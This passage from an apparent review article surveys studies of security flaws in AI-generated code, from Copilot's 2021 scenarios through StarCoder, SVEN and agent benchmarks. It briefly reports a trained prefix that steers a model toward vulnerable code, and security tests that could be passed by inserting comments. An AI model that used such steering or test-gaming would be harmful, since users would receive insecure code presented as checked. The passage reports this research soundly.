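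| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| Insecure password storage (CWE-522) | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Incorrect file permissions (CWE-732) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
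| Credentials in the code (CWE-798) | 23 of 65 (35%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |

The table compares weaknesses rather than individual scenarios because the scenario numbers don't always match. For example, the program that Majdinasab and colleagues label 306-2 changes a user's email address, which is scenario 306-0 in the original study.

The results partly fit GitHub's announcement. Hard-coded credentials disappeared and path traversal became less common, but SQL injection remained frequent even though the filter targeted it. Unsafe loading of YAML, a text format for structured data, became about twice as common. Python's YAML library has a safe function, `safe_load`, but Copilot often used the unsafe `load` instead.

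Some of the largest improvements may come from changes in how the researchers judged the programs. They had to replace the original CodeQL queries for credentials and one path traversal scenario. For password storage, they ignored the strength of the function that scrambles the password, although weak functions were a main reason programs were judged vulnerable in 2021. They also report that Copilot's top suggestions used stronger functions, so part of the improvement in password storage may be real.

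Without the seven scenarios affected by these changes, the share of vulnerable programs was nearly the same in both years, at 34.0% (149 of 438) in 2021 and 34.9% (109 of 312) in 2023. But the 2023 figure depends heavily on a few scenarios that produced many programs, since the number of valid programs per scenario ranged from 1 to 32. If the remaining 22 scenarios count equally, the share falls from 36.0% in 2021 to 26.9% in 2023. Across all 29 scenarios, the number of vulnerable top suggestions fell from 11 to 5.

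Copilot therefore probably improved on these tasks between 2021 and 2023, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the effect of the filter cannot be separated from that of the new model.

### Flaws in published projects

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* examined whether vulnerable suggestions ended up in published software, which the research above does not show. In the latest version, from 2025, Fu and colleagues examined 733 files, 672 from Copilot and the rest from two similar tools, CodeWhisperer and Codeium. They found weaknesses in 200 of the files (27.3%). Older accounts, including the one by Majdinasab and colleagues, give about 36%, the figure from an earlier version of the paper.

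GitHub does not mark AI-written code, so the researchers had to rely on programmers who disclosed it themselves. They searched for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" in Python and JavaScript projects, then read the results and discarded solutions to programming exercises. If a project's description said that Copilot had written everything, they included all its Python and JavaScript files. If a comment credited Copilot with part of a file, they counted only weaknesses in that part. They scanned each file with CodeQL and a second tool for its language, and checked the warnings by hand.

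The 200 files contained 628 weaknesses of 43 types. Many were of types that Pearce and colleagues had tested, including 60 cases of cross-site scripting, 39 of operating system command injection, 29 of path traversal and 27 of SQL injection. This is good evidence that such flaws reached public code.

The study is much weaker evidence of how often Copilot's code in real projects had security flaws. Programmers who credit Copilot in a comment may differ from those who don't, and most of the projects were small and little known. The count also covered every type of weakness, rather than one chosen in advance, and included some that have little to do with security, such as code that never runs. The most common type, with 114 cases, was the use of predictable random numbers, which is dangerous when generating a password but usually harmless in a game.

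The larger collection by Schreiber and Tippe adds little about Copilot, because only 42 of its 861 vulnerable files came from that tool. Neither study compared the AI-generated files with human-written code from similar projects, so neither can show whether Copilot made published software less secure.

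## How the scenarios became a benchmark and what replaced it

Because Pearce and colleagues had published their scenarios, other researchers could run them on any model that writes code. By 2023 the scenarios had become a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This use showed that code can pass as safe only because it does nothing useful, and that the static analysis used to check it misses some flaws. Newer benchmarks run the code instead.

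### Comparing models

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, used the scenarios to test open code models, including their own StarCoderBase, built in a collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The collaboration included Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who co-wrote the 2021 study. The team kept the 40 scenarios for Top 25 weaknesses that had an automated check and generated 25 programs for each, or 1,000 per model. The "completion" test gave the model only the code before the gap it had to fill, and the "insertion" test also gave it the code after the gap.

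| Model | Format | Valid programs | Vulnerable share of valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | Completion | 855 (85.5%) | 39.8% |
| StarCoderBase | Insertion | 987 (98.7%) | 35.9% |
| InCoder-6B | Completion | 871 (87.1%) | 35.5% |
| InCoder-6B | Insertion | 854 (85.4%) | 34.3% |
| CodeGen-16B-Multi | Completion | 955 (95.5%) | 43.2% |
| code-cushman-001 (OpenAI) | Completion | 964 (96.4%) | 42.3% |

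All the results are close to the 2021 figure, so the problem was not specific to Copilot. Li and colleagues also conclude that their model, StarCoderBase, had the lowest share of vulnerable code among models with more than 95% valid code. This comparison mixes the two formats, because StarCoderBase exceeded 95% valid code only in insertion, which the team did not test on CodeGen or code-cushman-001. In completion, its vulnerable share was 2.5 percentage points lower than that of code-cushman-001.

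A difference that small means little. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, retested StarCoderBase on the same 40 scenarios and found 35.6% of its valid programs vulnerable, about four percentage points lower than in the earlier completion test. They also tested its successor, StarCoder2, in three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

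| Parameters | StarCoderBase, vulnerable | StarCoder2, vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 24.6% | 12.2% |
| 7 billion | 26.5% | 39.8% |
| 15 billion | 35.6% | 39.2% |

The two larger StarCoder2 models did worse than their predecessors, although they were better at programming overall. Lozhkov and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of writing more valid and working code, since a program that does more has more chances to go wrong. Their table does not support the part about valid code, because both models produced slightly fewer valid programs than the ones they replaced. The part about working code is plausible, but it rests on "some manual inspection" rather than a measurement. It also does not explain the result for the smallest StarCoder2 model, which beat the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase on many programming tests yet had by far the lowest vulnerable share.

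### Steering a model towards secure code

Researchers also used the scenarios to test ways to make models safer. One was SVEN, which He and Vechev introduced in *Large Language Models for Code*. A language model converts its input text into lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. SVEN adds a short, trained sequence of such lists at the start, which acts like earlier text that favours secure code. The sequence is about 0.1% of the model's size, and the model itself doesn't change.

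To train it, He and Vechev collected about 800 pairs of programs from GitHub, each showing the code before and after a security fix. In the lines the fix had changed, the training pushed the model towards the secure version. In the other lines, it penalised departures from the model's normal behaviour so that the model would still write working code.

They tested SVEN on 18 scenarios adapted from the 2021 study, covering nine types of weakness. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, the share of valid programs that were secure rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. A second sequence, trained to favour vulnerable code, lowered the share from 59.1% to 36.8%. Adding the comment "The following code is secure" did not bring a similar improvement, and asking Copilot for secure code had not clearly helped either.

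He and Vechev checked whether the model could still program by testing it on HumanEval, a separate set of general programming problems that OpenAI had published with Codex. The model's chance of solving a problem at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%, which they considered acceptable. These results did not show whether the programs that counted as secure in the 18 scenarios did what the scenarios asked.

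### Secure code that does not work

Fu, Baker and colleagues tested both properties on the same programs in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024). Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts, 31 of them adapted from the 2021 scenarios. They had to rewrite many prompts because the originals were too vague to test. For example, one scenario called for code to "unsubscribe" an email address without specifying what should happen in the database. In the new version, the code must delete the address, and a test checks whether it is gone.

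The team also changed the measure. He and Vechev, like the 2021 study, had removed duplicates and invalid programs before calculating a percentage:

- Security rate = distinct valid programs that are secure ÷ all distinct valid programs
- Secure-pass rate = programs that are secure and pass the functional test ÷ all programs generated

If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure, working one once, its security rate is 50%, because removing duplicates leaves only two programs. Its secure-pass rate is 10%, which is closer to what a user would experience.

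For one prompt, based on scenario 79-0 from the 2021 study, whether SVEN or the unmodified model scored better depended on the measure. The prompt asks for a web page that greets a visitor by name, and the risk is cross-site scripting. All of SVEN's valid programs were secure, for a security rate of 100%, compared with 22.8% for the unmodified model. But its secure-pass rate was only 4%, compared with 18%, so the other 96% of its output must have failed because it did not work.

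Such failures occurred on other prompts. When asked for code to check whether a web address responds, the model with SVEN wrote only comments, which cannot contain a vulnerability. When asked for code to delete an email address, it wrote a database command that was little more than the word `SELECT`.

The greeting page is an extreme case. Over all 91 prompts, SVEN still came out ahead, but by much less than its security rate suggested:

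| Measure | Unmodified model | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Programs that work | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Secure-pass rate | 26.1% | 29.1% |

This was also a harder test than SVEN's own, because only 33 of the prompts concerned the nine weaknesses it was trained on. Among the programs that worked, the average share that were secure rose from 41% to 52% with SVEN, although it produced fewer working programs.

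Fu and colleagues proposed a different method, which forces chosen text, such as the name of a safe function, into the program and blocks unsafe alternatives. It raised the same model's secure-pass rate to 51.3%, though a person had to write rules for each prompt.

Neither method solved the problem in a later comparison. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested them on 146 working programs that scanning tools had flagged as insecure. SVEN turned 69 of these into code that passed the scanners but no longer worked, and Fu and colleagues' method did the same to 31. The researchers read these broken programs and found that the methods had simply removed the risky code from most of them (75% for SVEN and 68% for the other method).

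### What static analysis misses

Fu and colleagues used functional tests, but they still judged security with CodeQL and a second static analysis tool. CodeQL can raise false alarms, as it did in scenario 787-0, and later studies found that it can also miss most of the flaws in a set of programs.

Dai and colleagues checked a sample of programs by hand and reported results for 42, half of them vulnerable. CodeQL found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms. Two language models acting as judges found 20 and 21, but they also flagged 18 and 21 of the 21 safe programs, so they barely distinguished vulnerable programs from safe ones. CodeQL did much better in the manual check by Sun and colleagues, probably because their tests concentrated on weaknesses that it covers well. Many of the 2021 scenarios also involve such weaknesses, so the results from Dai and colleagues don't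 mean that the original study missed vulnerabilities at a similar rate.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used Z3, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a formula, to prove that flaws exist. Their main example is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result above 4,294,967,295 wraps around and starts again from zero. If n is 1,073,741,825, the product wraps around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers. Writing all those integers would overrun the reserved memory.

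Blain and Noiseux generated 250 programs with five models, and Z3 reported a proven flaw in 90. Six widely used tools together missed 88 of the 90 (97.8%), and CodeQL missed all 90. The other two contained a risky text function, which one tool flagged without detecting the overflow.

This does not mean that such tools miss 98% of all vulnerabilities, because the comparison used only flaws that Blain and Noiseux's own tool had found, mostly of a kind it was designed to detect. The two founded the company behind that tool. The programs came from just 50 prompts and from models that were no longer the most capable, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

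The word "proven" also needs qualifying, because the proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic and lets n take any value. On most modern computers, C performs this multiplication with 64 bits, so a positive 32-bit n could not make it wrap around. In a real program, other code might also limit n. The paper explains its method of proof only for integer overflow, but 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose ordinary integers do not overflow. The authors ran seven selected programs and triggered faults in six, which is stronger evidence, but only for those six.

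### Testing code by attacking it

The most direct way to avoid both problems is to run the generated program, check that it works and then attack it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) did this for AI agents, which can read a project's files, write code and run commands without supervision.

The benchmark uses 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 from company software. The researchers created 450 tasks by removing the flawed function, the whole file containing it, or a larger part of the source code from the vulnerable projects. The agent must rewrite the missing code using a specification that describes what the code should do but never mentions security. It succeeds only if its code passes hidden tests of both function and security.

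In one task, a Java service connects storage to a computer by running the system command `mount`. The security tests supply a folder name that ends in a second command, then check whether the computer runs that command. Four of the six agents passed the folder name to the system as a separate piece of data, so the attack failed. The other two built the whole command as one line of text, and the attack succeeded. All six versions passed the functional tests.

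Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues inherited from an earlier collection searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass some of them by including the right comment. The team rewrote these tests and added two safeguards. An empty submission had to fail both sets of tests, and the vulnerable code had to fail the security tests even with the text of the fix pasted in as comments.

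Each agent attempted every task once. The researchers then gave four of the agents the same tasks with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent's model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
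| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 did best, but it was only two tasks ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol. The reminder helped three of the four agents considerably and hardly affected how often their code worked. The agents could therefore write more secure code than they did by default, although they still failed most tasks. Blain and Noiseux had found a much smaller benefit, with security instructions reducing the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, but they tested older models on different tasks.

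Agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts were working and secure. They did worst when security depended on a rule about what the program should allow. The share of working and secure attempts was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server fetch something it should not, and 0.7% for exposure of sensitive information.

Some of these failures may be due as much to the specification as to the agent. In one task, the program had to read a file from an address supplied by the user. All six agents let it read any file on the server, including the system's list of user accounts, while the official fix allows only files in one folder. A cautious programmer might have added such a limit or asked about it, but the specification did not mention one and the agents could not ask anyone.

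The surrounding code mattered too, as it had for Copilot. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 20.0% of the tasks that removed only a function and 30.7% of those that removed the most code. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code leads an agent to recreate the original flaw, whereas an agent that writes a whole module can choose a safer design. Security experts who examined failed attempts also found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory.

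### Why the results do not form a trend

The 2021 figure of 60% secure and the 2026 figure of 25% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI-written code became less secure. The 2021 figure is a share of distinct valid programs, whether or not they worked, while the 2026 figure is a share of all tasks and requires working code. A closer counterpart to the 40% of programs found vulnerable in 2021 is the share of Claude Fable 5's working programs that failed the security tests, which was 72% (297 of 410).

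Even these two figures are not comparable, because the tasks are too different. According to Wu and colleagues, the code generated in the 2021 scenarios averages about 20 lines. In their own benchmark, the missing code averages 155 lines in the smallest type of task and 4,120 in the largest. Every task in their benchmark comes from a place where human programmers had made a mistake, and the selection from public records favoured large projects and complicated fixes. To show whether security has improved, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks and judge the results in the same way.

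The benchmarks do share one limitation, which is that both look only for the weakness each task targets.

There is also a conflict of interest, because several of the authors work for Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes Qwen3.8-Max. That model helped write the tests, drafted the specifications and was then evaluated on them. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it came third, but it might have done worse on tasks prepared without its help. Human experts reviewed every specification and test suite, which reduces the risk.

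The results describe six particular models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones, to which these percentages do not necessarily apply.

### Award and reprint

The 2021 study remained influential as other researchers moved beyond its method. According to NYU Tandon, it received a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. *Communications of the ACM* reprinted the shortened version as a Research Highlight in 2025. In the accompanying *Technical Perspective*, Thorsten Holz recommends using the study's approach to analyse other code models, such as StarCoder and CodeGen. StarCoder's developers had already tested both models on the study's scenarios in 2023.
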